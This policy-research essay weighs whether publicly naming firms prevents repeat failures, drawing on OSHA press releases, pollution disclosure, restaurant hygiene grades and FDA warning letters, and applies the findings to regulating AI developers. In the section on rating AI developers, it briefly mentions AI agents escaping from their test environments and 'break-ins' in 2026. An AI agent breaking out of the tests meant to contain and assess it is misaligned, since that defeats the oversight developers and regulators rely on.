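Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would have to conduct 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. He explained the reasoning to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA conducts about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometers and finds about 30% fewer violations than it otherwise would. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace reduces its violations by 48%, so the press release achieved about 30/48 as much at each of the 311 workplaces as a previous inspection would have. These rounded figures give 311 × 30/48, or about 194 inspections, slightly below the published 210.

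The estimate depends heavily on which neighbors Johnson includes. In the 2017 draft, he estimated "at least 40" inspections because he counted only the 20 or so within 5 kilometers.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to inspections because it counts a press release's effect on every neighbor, but an inspection's effect only on the workplace that OSHA visits. Enforcement can deter neighbors without a press release. In a study of water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a single fine on one plant made the regulator much more credible to all plants. OSHA also needs an inspection before it has any violations to publicize. Johnson's estimate is a good reason to publicize the results of inspections, but it does not show that publicity could replace them.

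Safety+Health's article wrongly applies the estimate to the offending employer as well as its neighbors. Johnson's calculation includes only the neighbors.

### Why the neighbors improved

Safety may have improved because managers learned from the press releases what OSHA was looking for. If so, they should have focused on the kinds of violations the releases described. Johnson found that those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection, which he took as evidence against this explanation. But the publicized kinds were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25%, compared with about 15% for the others. Learning may therefore explain part of the improvement.

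Johnson favors the explanation that employers feared their workers' reactions. Workers who read about a dangerous employer might quit, demand higher pay or insist on repairs, and they can do this more easily where unions are strong. Among workplaces within 10 kilometers, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations in areas where unions were relatively common and had no effect where they were rare. Johnson also found that violations fell only in states without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting employees decline to pay dues.

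These comparisons are suggestive, but areas with strong unions also differ in their politics and industries, and Johnson did not observe workers making demands. Local news coverage also seems to matter. The effect was more than twice as large where the main newspaper had a small circulation, and smaller papers were more likely to report on OSHA's releases.

Press releases may also prompt more workers to report hazards. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, examined 554 OSHA press releases issued between 2003 and 2023 and more than a million tips to the agency from workers and others. They compared counties that had a press release with counties in the same state where a fine had fallen below the threshold for one. Over the six months after a release, tips about other workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%,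 inspections prompted by tips rose by about 14%, and violations found by inspectors rose by about 21%.

The rise in violations that Heese and Leonelli found does not necessarily contradict Johnson's results, because they measured total violations and he measured violations per inspection. Inspectors who make more visits can find more violations even if each workplace is becoming safer. Heese and Leonelli also found fewer injuries, and estimate that the 554 releases prevented 144 injuries, about one for every four releases.

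Some of the neighbors' improvement may therefore have come from inspections that workers requested rather than from managers' fear of embarrassment. Tips cannot explain all of it, because the increase in tips lasted only about six months, while Johnson's effect lasted three years. Heese and Leonelli also cannot show how much of the fall in injuries came from tips, since the same press releases may have frightened managers. Still, their results suggest that publicity works better when readers can call an inspector, because tips rose only after releases that news outlets covered, and mainly after those that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program.

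### The effect on the named workplace

Johnson also checked what inspectors found when they returned to the workplaces near the threshold. In the published appendix, workplaces fined just above the threshold had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than those fined just below it, a large difference given that the comparison group averaged 2.54. At first sight, this is good evidence of specific deterrence.

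However, the result depends on which inspections he includes. OSHA observes violations only when it inspects, and many inspections follow a complaint, an accident or a referral from another agency. Suppose publicity leads workers at a fairly safe factory to complain about minor hazards. Inspectors will then visit more fairly safe factories and find fewer violations per visit, even if no factory has changed. The appendix expresses the problem as a sum:

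*Observed difference in violations = true effect of publicity + difference in which workplaces OSHA inspects*

To remove the second term, Johnson excluded inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents. The difference shrank to 0.64 fewer violations, with a margin of error of about 1.5 either way, so naming might have made these workplaces considerably safer or done nothing. Fines at the later inspections were slightly higher for the workplaces above the threshold, though that could easily be due to chance. The neighbors' improvement was much more robust. In the 2017 draft, it was just as large when Johnson looked only at inspections OSHA had planned in advance.

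Even the larger estimate for named workplaces is hard to believe. It measures the effect of crossing the threshold, which raised the chance of a press release by only about 20 percentage points among workplaces with fines near it. If the increase was the same for the workplaces in this comparison, each press release would have prevented about seven violations at a later inspection, but the comparison workplaces averaged only 2.5. Publicity may still have helped, but the estimate is almost certainly too large.

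Johnson's earlier drafts were more cautious about this result than much of the later publicity for his study. In *Public Safety Announcements* (2014), he said the estimates for named workplaces were mostly statistically insignificant and changed with the range of fines he included. In 2017, with more data, he called them "suggestive". That still fairly describes the published figures, which come from only 468 later inspections, or 254 after the exclusions.

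A firm can also reduce its violations without preventing a repeat failure. A factory could fix its wiring and guardrails but leave unrepaired the machine that had injured someone. OSHA classes a violation as "repeat" when it has already cited the employer for the same condition or hazard. These violations would be a much closer match for repeat failures at an AI company than total violations are. In the appendix, Johnson combines them with willful violations and reports a fall among the neighbors, but he gives no such figure for the named workplaces.

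Finally, Johnson measured what publicity adds to something close to a corrective order, not the effect of naming by itself. OSHA had inspected and fined the workplaces on both sides of the threshold, and its citations normally set a date by which the employer must correct each hazard. The added effect could be small because the inspection and fine had already prompted most of the repairs.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

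Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known disclosure rule for pollution, in 1986. It requires many industrial facilities to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the EPA published the first figures in 1989. Konar and Cohen found in *Information As Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell the most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

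This is some evidence of specific deterrence, because the companies that investors punished most also improved most. But those companies may have had more room for cheap reductions. Some may have had an unusually bad year, in which case their emissions would probably have fallen anyway. Other regulation was also changing at the time. At oil refineries, for example, much of the fall in toxic emissions seems to have been a by-product of conventional rules on other pollutants.

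More fundamentally, companies supply the figures themselves, and many are estimates. A factory can lower its reported emissions by changing how it estimates them, without releasing any less. Residents made little visible use of the information. House prices barely rose near plants that reported large reductions, although buyers may simply have found the data hard to interpret.

An AI developer would have even more control over its yearly safety incident figures, because it could report fewer incidents by searching its logs less thoroughly.

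### British Columbia's list of polluters

British Columbia allows an unusually direct comparison between naming and traditional enforcement. In July 1990, its environment ministry began publishing a list of polluters twice a year while continuing to issue orders and take companies to court. The list gave each operation's name and location, why it was included and how many times it had appeared before.

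*Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999) examines the province's 23 pulp and paper plants and concludes that the list had a larger effect on both emissions and compliance than orders, fines and other penalties. It measures the effect on the listed plants' own later behavior, so this is evidence of specific deterrence, and it favors naming over the main alternative.

The timing weakens the conclusion, though, because the province introduced much stricter pollution standards in December 1990, five months after the first list. For coastal mills using the most common chemical process, it cut the limit on biological oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste removes from water, from 30 to 7.5 kilograms per tonne of output. It also raised the maximum fine from C$50,000 to C$3 million. Foulon and colleagues tried to separate these changes from the effect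 of the list, and found that the new standards and penalties had also reduced emissions significantly. But a plant listed after 1990 had good reason to expect a large fine if it did not improve, so fear of the fine may explain part of the apparent effect of publicity.

Orders and fines may also work better than they appear to. If officials used them mainly against the most stubborn polluters, those plants would have improved less than others under any kind of enforcement. With so few plants, statistical controls cannot fully correct for this.

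Naming did not stop every repeat failure. The list recorded when a firm was appearing for the second time, or even the fourth. A similar count could be useful for AI, because it would alert people to repeat failures when they had forgotten the earlier ones.

Two other features of the list are relevant to AI. The ministry could name a firm for submitting incomplete monitoring data, which made it harder to avoid publicity by withholding information. It also named operations that obeyed the law but still caused it "concern". By 1993, companies were complaining about this, and critics considered the criteria subjective and inconsistent between regional offices. The ministry dropped that part of the list in 1994. An AI regulator that named developers for lawful but dangerous conduct might face the same complaints, especially while experts disagree about what safe conduct requires.

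### Indonesia's color ratings

Indonesia's PROPER program, which published its first ratings in 1995, rates factories' environmental performance by color, from gold for the best to black for the worst. It is not purely a publicity sanction, because good performers receive attention too. A 1997 study by Shakeb Afsah and others, cited by Foulon and colleagues, found that the factories in the first round reduced their discharges of biological oxygen demand by about 45% within 18 months.

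The study cannot show that the ratings caused this result. It compared the factories only with their own past and not with similar unrated factories, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as closer attention from officials or new equipment that the factories would have bought anyway. Unlike a press release, though, the color scale lets managers benefit from making repairs, because a factory that improves can earn a better color in the next round.

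### Drinking-water reports

The evidence on disclosure from US water suppliers is somewhat better. Since Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996, community suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Larger utilities had to mail the report to customers, while smaller ones could use other methods.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the larger utilities that had to mail water-quality reports to customers reduced total violations by 30–44%. More severe health violations fell by 40–57%, according to the website Transparency Policy. The main weakness is that larger utilities usually have more money and staff, so they might have improved faster than smaller ones without the reports.

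A national study also concluded that the disclosure requirement reduced health-related violations. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) matched similar suppliers in a dataset covering 1990–2001 and compared how their records changed.

Most households cannot choose another water supplier, so the utilities probably did not fear losing customers. They may have feared angry residents and local politicians, or their managers may have paid more attention to violations they would have to describe in a letter. This supports the argument for naming AI developers, because it suggests publicity can work even when few customers switch. But people have a more obvious reason to care about water they drink every day than about an AI company's internal testing.

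The records are also unreliable. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office found that 14 sampled states had failed to report or had misreported 26% of health violations. If the prospect of a letter to customers made some utilities less careful about testing or reporting, their recorded violations would have fallen without any improvement in the water.

### Specific and general deterrence compared

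| Program | Type | Effect on the exposed firms | Effect on other firms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Naming | 1.4 fewer later violations for those above the threshold; no clear effect after excluding inspections that events at the workplace prompted | 73% fewer violations within 5 km and 30% within 50 km | Small sample for named workplaces |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Disclosure rule | Larger cuts in reported emissions where share prices had fallen most | Not measured separately | Companies report their own figures |
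| British Columbia's list | Naming | Larger effect than orders and fines | Not measured separately | Stricter standards and fines began at almost the same time |
| PROPER | Public rating | About 45% lower discharges within 18 months | Not measured separately | No comparison group |
| Drinking-water reports | Disclosure rule | 30–44% fewer violations at larger utilities | Not measured separately | Gaps in the records; larger utilities differ from smaller ones |

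Only Johnson clearly separates deterrence of the exposed firm from deterrence of other firms, and his evidence is strong only for other firms. The remaining studies report more encouraging results for exposed firms but show less convincingly that publicity was responsible. Disclosure rules also blur the distinction because every firm has to publish its figures. A water utility that improves may be reacting to last year's embarrassing report or trying to avoid one next year.

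The Clean Air Act watch list remains better evidence that naming can improve the named firm, though closer state oversight may explain part of that result. Publicity therefore seems able to prevent some repeat failures, but nearly all the evidence comes from firms that regulators were also inspecting, fining or ordering to improve.

### How AI differs

Johnson's estimate that one press release was worth 210 inspections depends heavily on the number of similar firms. The estimate is so high because each release affected workplaces that OSHA inspected 311 times over the next three years. Suppose that naming an AI developer improved five rivals by the same 30%, and that an inspection would have improved each by 48%. By the same arithmetic, the press release would be worth about three inspections. One improvement at a frontier developer might prevent far more harm than one at a machine shop,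 but publicity would affect far fewer firms than it did for OSHA.

Naming can work even in a small industry. British Columbia had only 23 pulp and paper plants, and the list still appears to have influenced them. But those plants had numerical pollution limits, so the ministry could say exactly which limit a plant had exceeded, and readers could see whether it later complied. OSHA's inspectors similarly count violations of published standards. The American AI laws rely mainly on safety frameworks that each developer writes for itself, so two developers could behave identically while only one broke its own rules. An AI regulator could still describe a serious incident accurately, but neither the public nor researchers could easily tell whether the developer became safer afterward.

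Inspection may be the most important difference. OSHA and its state partners conducted about 75,000 inspections in 2016. These let officials discover violations that employers had not reported, and let Johnson check what happened after the press releases. Inspectors could also follow up on tips from workers. The American AI laws create no comparable inspection program, although Illinois will require audits, and the EU's power to examine models is still new.

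Without inspections, a regulator would often learn about a failure only from the developer, or from a victim such as Hugging Face. A developer would therefore have a better chance of hiding its next failure than an employer that OSHA had named, because an inspector might visit the employer anyway.

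## What restaurant hygiene grades show about public ratings

Restaurants, unlike AI developers, get regular inspections. Many cities and counties summarize the results in a letter grade that every restaurant must post at its entrance. This is a disclosure rule, though a posted C works much like naming. For years, the best-known evidence that public ratings improve safety was a finding that grades in Los Angeles had cut hospitalizations for food-related illness by 20%. Fung and colleagues relied on it in *Full Disclosure* when they made restaurant grades their model of targeted transparency. A later study with more data attributed the drop to the end of a salmonella outbreak.

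### How an inspection becomes a grade

In Los Angeles County, inspectors start at 100 points and deduct a set number for each violation, such as five for food at an unsafe temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A restaurant needs 90 points for an A. Jin and Leslie (2005), in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*, explain that before 1998 the county neither published the scores nor fined restaurants for violations. It closed a restaurant only in severe cases, such as an infestation or two consecutive scores below 60. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county adopted letter grades the next month, and they took effect in January 1998.

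New York City began grading restaurants in July 2010. Inspectors give points for violations, and a restaurant with 13 or fewer earns an A, 14–27 a B and 28 or more a C. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015) describes several chances to avoid posting a bad grade. A restaurant that misses an A at its first inspection isn't graded until a second inspection within a month. If it then earns a B or C, it can contest the violations at a tribunal and post a "Grade Pending" sign until the hearing.

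### The Los Angeles finding

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie first reported the 20% drop in 2003, using hospital records from 1995 to 1999. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California to account for statewide changes. They also compared food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner kitchens should not affect.

Food-related hospitalizations in Los Angeles fell 13%, from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998, while those in the rest of the state rose 3%. Using a statistical model to adjust for other differences, Jin and Leslie estimated that grades reduced these hospitalizations by about 20%.

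Customers seemed to react too. Jin and Leslie found that a restaurant's revenue rose by 5.7% with an A and 0.7% with a B, and fell by 1% with a C. Before the county posted grades, changes in a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue.

But besides posting grades, the county required managers to take food-safety training, hired dozens more inspectors and closed restaurants at three times the usual rate, as Ho and colleagues report in the online appendix to their reanalysis. It also adopted a policy of closing any restaurant with critical violations at successive routine inspections. Even if the 20% drop were real, these tougher measures, which resemble corrective orders more than publicity, might explain part of it.

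### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, first reproduced the original result from the same five years of hospital data. They then extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file. These reports capture many more cases than hospital records do. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed salmonella illnesses a year but only about 210 salmonella hospitalizations.

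The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in the south of the state around 1994, and the main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers adopted stricter safety practices, including testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region. Northern California had no similar fall because it had escaped the outbreak. The original study's data began in 1995, after the peak, so the study wrongly attributed Los Angeles's recovery to the grades.

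Neighboring Orange County did not grade restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell from 24.8 cases per 100,000 people in 1994 to 11.0 in 1999. The rate in Los Angeles fell from 25.2 to 11.8. In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced grades, the rate dropped by 41% in Orange County and by 20% in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the rest of Southern California as if the counties there had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. In the model, these imaginary grades appeared to cut hospitalizations by 24–27%, the same range as in their replication for Los Angeles.

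### A missing term in the model

The original model also had a statistical flaw. It used separate trends for food-related illnesses and other digestive disorders in Los Angeles but the same trend for both everywhere else. The table shows approximate changes in hospitalizations after grading began when the model compares Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. The figures are converted from the logarithms in the study.

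| Type of hospitalization | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Rest of Southern California, as the original model fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-related illness | −17% | −17% | −5% |
| Other digestive disorders | +8% | +9% | −5% |

The two regions changed almost identically, so grades seem to have made no difference. But the original model replaces the two trends outside Los Angeles with their average, a 5% fall. Los Angeles then appears to have an unusually large drop in food-related illness and an unusual rise in other disorders. The model's estimate that grades reduced food-related hospitalizations by about a quarter is the sum of these two errors.

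When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with all of California, as the original study had done, correcting the flaw reduced the estimated effect to 14–18%, depending on whether a city required restaurants to post their grades. When they also included campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that the original study had left out, the estimate fell to about 10% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

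### The reply and the remaining dispute

In a published reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that food-related hospitalizations fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They report that the decline is pronounced compared with central and Northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest this may be because the grades also improved safety in neighboring counties.

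In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) argue that such a wide spillover is implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness had been falling there since 1994. The apparent effect also reached full strength across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants and inspected each only once or twice a year, so many could not have been graded by then.

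Both sides now agree that Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California followed similar paths. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie also accept that results from the corrected model are "more trustworthy". They still disagree about why the paths were similar and whether campylobacter belongs in the analysis. Jin and Leslie, citing other research, say that it rarely causes restaurant outbreaks, while Handan-Nader and Ho cite studies that trace many individual infections to restaurant meals.

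The outbreak is the better explanation. Handan-Nader and Ho added just two earlier years of data and found that Los Angeles was already diverging from Northern California before it introduced grades. That makes Northern California a poor comparison, and the surviving effect depends mainly on it.

This does not prove that grades have no effect on health. In a working-paper version of the reanalysis, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that sounder methods could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospitalizations. Better evidence comes from a randomized trial in Seattle and the surrounding King County, where Ho helped design the grading system. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% effect on illness and found no evidence of a health benefit. Grades might still have a smaller effect, but one as large as originally reported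 now seems unlikely.

### New York's results

In New York, Meltzer and colleagues found that final inspection scores improved by about four points, or 17%, when grades began, and then kept improving slowly. Four points is less than the minimum penalty for a single "critical" violation, such as serving unwashed salad. Scores at first inspections initially got slightly worse, so some of the early gain probably came from restaurants cleaning up before inspectors returned. But Meltzer and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found many more restaurants scoring in the A range at unannounced first inspections.

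Fines rose by about $65 per inspection at first and then fell below their old level. From January 2011 the city stopped fining restaurants that earned an A at inspection, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that kitchens got cleaner. The effect on total restaurant sales was unclear. Another study by the same research group found that restaurants with better grades had higher sales and were less likely to close, so customers may simply have switched restaurants.

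The evidence on illness is mildly encouraging. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after grading began, the city's salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. They also cite a survey in which 81% of adults had seen the grades, and 88% of those considered them when choosing where to eat. However, a city and the rest of its state can have different outbreaks and food suppliers, and such differences misled researchers in Los Angeles.

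There is more direct evidence on repeat failures from San Francisco, which worked with the review site Yelp to show an alert on the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that the alert reduced customers' intentions to buy by 9%, beyond a 12% drop from posting the low score itself, and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. This suggests that the alert deterred the restaurants that received it from failing again, although the study measured this by later inspection scores rather than by whether fewer customers got sick.

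### Comparisons between health agencies

Recent national studies look more favorable to grades. *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* (Henderson, 2022) describes a survey of US inspection agencies. Agencies that posted results at restaurants reported 55% fewer outbreaks on average than agencies that published them only online. Agencies that used any kind of grade reported 61% fewer than those that used none. A second study found a similar pattern in national outbreak data for 2016–2018.

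These studies compare agencies that chose different policies and may differ in many other ways. Only 149 of the 790 agencies contacted took part. Agencies also record only the outbreaks they detect, and the second study found that areas with more food poisoning complaints reported more outbreaks. An agency that makes complaining difficult could therefore appear to have safer restaurants.

*Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* (2024) adjusted for differences in how agencies look for outbreaks. It linked letter grades to fewer outbreaks and numerical scores to more. It found no statistically significant effect of how agencies disclosed the results. The study suggests that customers may find numbers harder to interpret, which could explain a lack of benefit but hardly an increase in outbreaks.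 More likely, the agencies that use numbers differ in some way that the study did not capture.

### Lenient inspectors and inconsistent scores

Before Los Angeles introduced grades, its restaurant inspection scores formed a smooth bell curve. Jin and Leslie found that scores afterward had a large spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a dip at 89. A restaurant cannot easily aim for exactly 90, so inspectors were probably forgiving a point in some cases. Inspectors told Jin and Leslie that restaurants put much more pressure on them once grades were public. Jin and Leslie regard this leniency as mild grade inflation, provided that inspectors don't also raise scores well below 90.

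Average scores in the county's poorer areas rose from 74.5 before grading to 89.8 in its first year, and in richer areas from 78.8 to 89.5. Some of this increase surely reflected cleaner kitchens. But the county had also changed its scoring rules, and any leniency by inspectors would also have raised the averages without improving hygiene.

Before he worked on the Los Angeles data, Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947, and inconsistent scoring in New York. According to Meltzer and colleagues, he calculated that a New York restaurant's earlier scores predicted less than 2% of its future grades, so a diner would learn very little from an A about what the next inspector would find. Ho attributes this mainly to inspectors applying complicated rules inconsistently, though kitchen conditions also change from day to day.

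An earlier study, *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004), found similar problems in 167,574 Tennessee inspections. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. None of the 12 most commonly cited violations was a critical safety hazard. On average, restaurants that had outbreaks had scored no differently from those with no reported outbreaks. So a restaurant could raise its score considerably without making its food much safer.

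### Sixteen years of influence

Ho and colleagues identified 44 jurisdictions in seven countries that considered publishing hygiene ratings after 2003, and in 27 of them someone cited the Los Angeles finding during the debate. A governor of the US Federal Reserve also cited the Los Angeles study in 2007 as evidence that disclosure changes how consumers and suppliers behave.

Nobody published a reexamination of the health result until 2019, partly because hospital data are hard to obtain. Rerunning the original calculation would not have exposed the problem, because it gives the same answer. Ho and colleagues noticed it only because they were planning the Seattle trial and could not understand why hospital data were too erratic to use there when such data had seemed so informative in Los Angeles.

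### Lessons for rating AI developers

Some organizations already publish safety ratings of AI companies, and a government might want to issue official ones. If a rating rewarded detailed safety frameworks, developers would probably write more detailed frameworks, but their agents might escape from tests as often as before. A rating based on secret tests of the models would be better.

Assessors would also face more pressure than restaurant inspectors do. A developer that needed 90 points to qualify for government contracts and received 89 could use lawyers and technical experts to challenge every deduction. The authority could reduce this pressure by publishing the underlying test results, so that less depended on one point. It should also have two assessors score each developer independently. New York assigns its inspectors at random, which stops a restaurant from choosing a lenient one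 but does not make inspectors score consistently.

It would be harder to tell whether public ratings worked for AI developers than for restaurants. Los Angeles had about 400 food-related hospitalizations a year, which was too few to measure the effect of grades reliably. Serious AI incidents are probably rarer, and there are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial like Seattle's.

A government could also misjudge the effect of ratings because of when it introduces them. Officials tend to introduce ratings after a crisis, when the number of failures may be about to fall anyway. If a government began rating developers in 2027, incidents might well drop because companies had already improved their test environments after the 2026 break-ins. To avoid crediting the ratings for that drop, the government would need several years of incident records from before the ratings began, collected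 by the same method as the later records.

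## Do demands for correction prevent repeat failures?

The FDA uses warning letters to name firms and ask them to correct violations, so the letters' record is relevant to both tools. When inspectors returned to firms the agency had warned in 1996, they found violations at about two-thirds. Stronger demands have also failed. Facebook and Twitter broke binding orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and Waymo's self-driving taxis kept passing stopped school buses after the company changed their software. But regulators mostly make such demands of firms that were already likely to fail again, so the demands may have prevented more failures than they appear to have.

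### The FDA's enforcement ladder

An FDA inspector who finds problems at a factory gives its managers a written list of them. The agency can follow up with a warning letter if the violations are serious enough that it might take the firm to court.

The firm usually has 15 working days to reply, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024). The FDA closes the case with a close-out letter only after it has verified the corrections, usually by inspecting again, and found no other significant violations. If the firm cannot or will not correct the problem, the agency can seize products, seek an injunction, impose certain fines or refer the case for prosecution. Injunction cases often end in a consent decree, a court-approved consent order.

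*Inside Warning Letters*, by Li and Gibbs, counts 3,678 FDA warning letters from January 2020 to September 2025, about a third of them from the agency's tobacco center. The FDA sent 408 letters in the first eight months of 2025, slightly more than in the same months of 2023 or 2024. Li and Gibbs both work at a law firm that advises FDA-regulated companies. The table combines their averages with one from *FDA Warning Letters* (1999), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General.

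| Step | What happens | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | Inspectors give managers a list of problems | End of the inspection |
| Warning letter | The FDA describes significant violations and asks for correction | 124 days after the inspection on average, against about 30 working days in the manual |
| Publication | The FDA posts the letter online | 19 days after sending it, on average |
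| Response | The firm describes its repairs | Within 15 working days of receiving the letter |
| Follow-up inspection | Inspectors check the repairs | 278 days after the letter on average, for letters sent in 1996 |
| Close-out letter | The FDA confirms the repairs | 486 days after the letter on average, for firms that get one |
| Escalation | The FDA turns to seizure, injunction, fines or prosecution | No fixed time |

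Only 11.7% of the letters had led to a close-out, down from 17.8% in a similar count in 2011. The other firms may still have made repairs. Some letters were too recent to close out, some violations cannot be undone, and Li and Gibbs also blame the agency's limited staff. For most firms, the public record does not show whether any repair worked.

Fifteen working days is about three weeks, so the average letter goes online around the time the firm's reply is due. Many firms must therefore plan their repairs before any customer has reacted, though they may still hurry because they know the letter will be published.

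### What inspectors found on their return

The HHS Office of Inspector General tracked every warning letter that six FDA district offices sent in fiscal year 1996. Almost 90% of firms replied within 15 days and described the corrections they intended to make. Inspectors returned to almost 60% of the firms and found new or repeated violations on about two-thirds of those visits. Even so, the FDA sent another warning letter in only 1% of all cases and took other enforcement action in 5%.

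The review nevertheless called warning letters effective, because investigators usually thought the remaining violations were minor and were satisfied with the firm's progress. That standard is reasonable for an agency that wants factories to improve, but it is less useful for judging repeat failures. The review did not separate old violations from new ones, so a firm that fixed ten violations and then committed a new one counts the same as a firm that fixed none.

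Firms also told the reviewers that they had often corrected everything on the inspector's list weeks or months before the warning letter arrived. If so, the private list prompted those repairs, and the letter named firms that had already made them. But the reviewers interviewed only 24 firms, and a firm has an interest in describing its letter as unnecessary.

No study isolates the effect of publishing a warning letter. The FDA routinely posts its letters, so researchers can't compare the firms that receive them with similar firms whose letters stayed private. The agency's uneven delays might provide a comparison. It posted a July 2025 letter to the company Whoop within a day, but took 355 days to post one to Future Diagnostics Solutions. If such delays are unrelated to how the firms behave, researchers could check whether firms fixed problems faster once their letters were online.

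Counting second warning letters would be a poor way to measure repeat failures, because the FDA's manual tells officials not to send a firm another letter for the same or similar violations, except in some situations. The count would therefore miss many of the repeat failures that matter most. The number of letters also depends on which administration is in office. *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration* (Nguyen, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, 2013) reports an average of 243 letters a year to drug companies in President Clinton's second term, 120 under President Bush and about 178 in President Obama's first three years. Much of the drop under Bush followed a new rule that the agency's lawyers must review every draft. A congressional report cited in the paper found that inspectors were observing about as many violations as before.

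In a companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General also found that some district offices sent almost five times as many letters as others. Some district staff doubted that headquarters would go to court if a firm ignored its letter, because lawsuits took too many resources, and firms that shared this doubt had less reason to obey.

### Banned stimulants in supplements

From 2013 to 2016, the FDA issued public notices against four stimulants that manufacturers were adding to weight-loss and sports supplements, and it sent warning letters to dozens of companies. Pieter Cohen, a physician at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, and his team compared 12 supplements bought in 2014 with the same products bought in 2017. Nine of the 12 later samples contained at least one of the four stimulants, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. SupplySide Supplement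 Journal's *Research* reports that half of the 12 contained two or more.

Three of the stimulants had become less common, but the fourth, DMBA, appeared only in the later samples. Some manufacturers may have replaced one banned ingredient with another. An AI developer could respond to an official notice similarly, by blocking the behavior cited in the notice without changing the training that caused it. The same training could then cause other failures.

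However, the team could retest only products that were still on sale. Gizmodo reports that these were 12 of 21 brands in which earlier tests had found banned stimulants. The other nine were no longer sold, perhaps partly because of the FDA, so the retest may understate the effect of the agency's action.

In a 2022 study, Cohen followed 31 products that the FDA had named in warning letters about stimulants. Manufacturers had recalled only one, and nine were still on sale an average of six years later, including five that contained a prohibited ingredient, according to Medical Xpress' *Supplement manufacturers often ignore FDA warning letters* (2022). The headline is somewhat harsh, since 22 of the 31 products were no longer available. But supplements leave the market for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group of products that received no letter. The paper describes the effect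 of warning letters on recalls and reformulation as "unknown", according to Nutraceuticals World.

The five products still show a clear failure of follow-up. The FDA had identified each product and its illegal ingredient years earlier, and could have done more than send a letter. Publicity may have had little effect here because some customers presumably bought the supplements for the stimulants.

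### Private notices about missing trial results

The FDA's requests for missing clinical-trial results show what a regulator can achieve without naming anyone. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the trial. When results seem overdue, the FDA can send the sponsor a letter called a "pre-notice". It did not publish these letters until December 2023.

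Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used a freedom-of-information request to obtain every pre-notice the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of the 57 sponsors that the FDA had contacted about missing results, more than 90% had since posted them. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) gives the median time to post as 22 days.

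The pre-notices very probably worked, although the study had no comparison group and Ramachandran told Craven that she could see no clear reason why the FDA had chosen these sponsors. Some sponsors would have posted their results eventually anyway. But many of the trials were long overdue, and it would be a strange coincidence if so many sponsors had decided to act within a few weeks of receiving a pre-notice.

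The FDA's pre-notices were private, but each one told the sponsor that the agency would check again after 30 days and warned of prosecution or fines of more than $10,000 a day. A sponsor that ignored the pre-notice could also receive a formal notice, which the agency publishes. All three sponsors that had received a formal notice by the time of the study posted their results within a month. Three cases are too few to show that publicity helps, especially since a formal notice also brings the sponsor closer to a fine.

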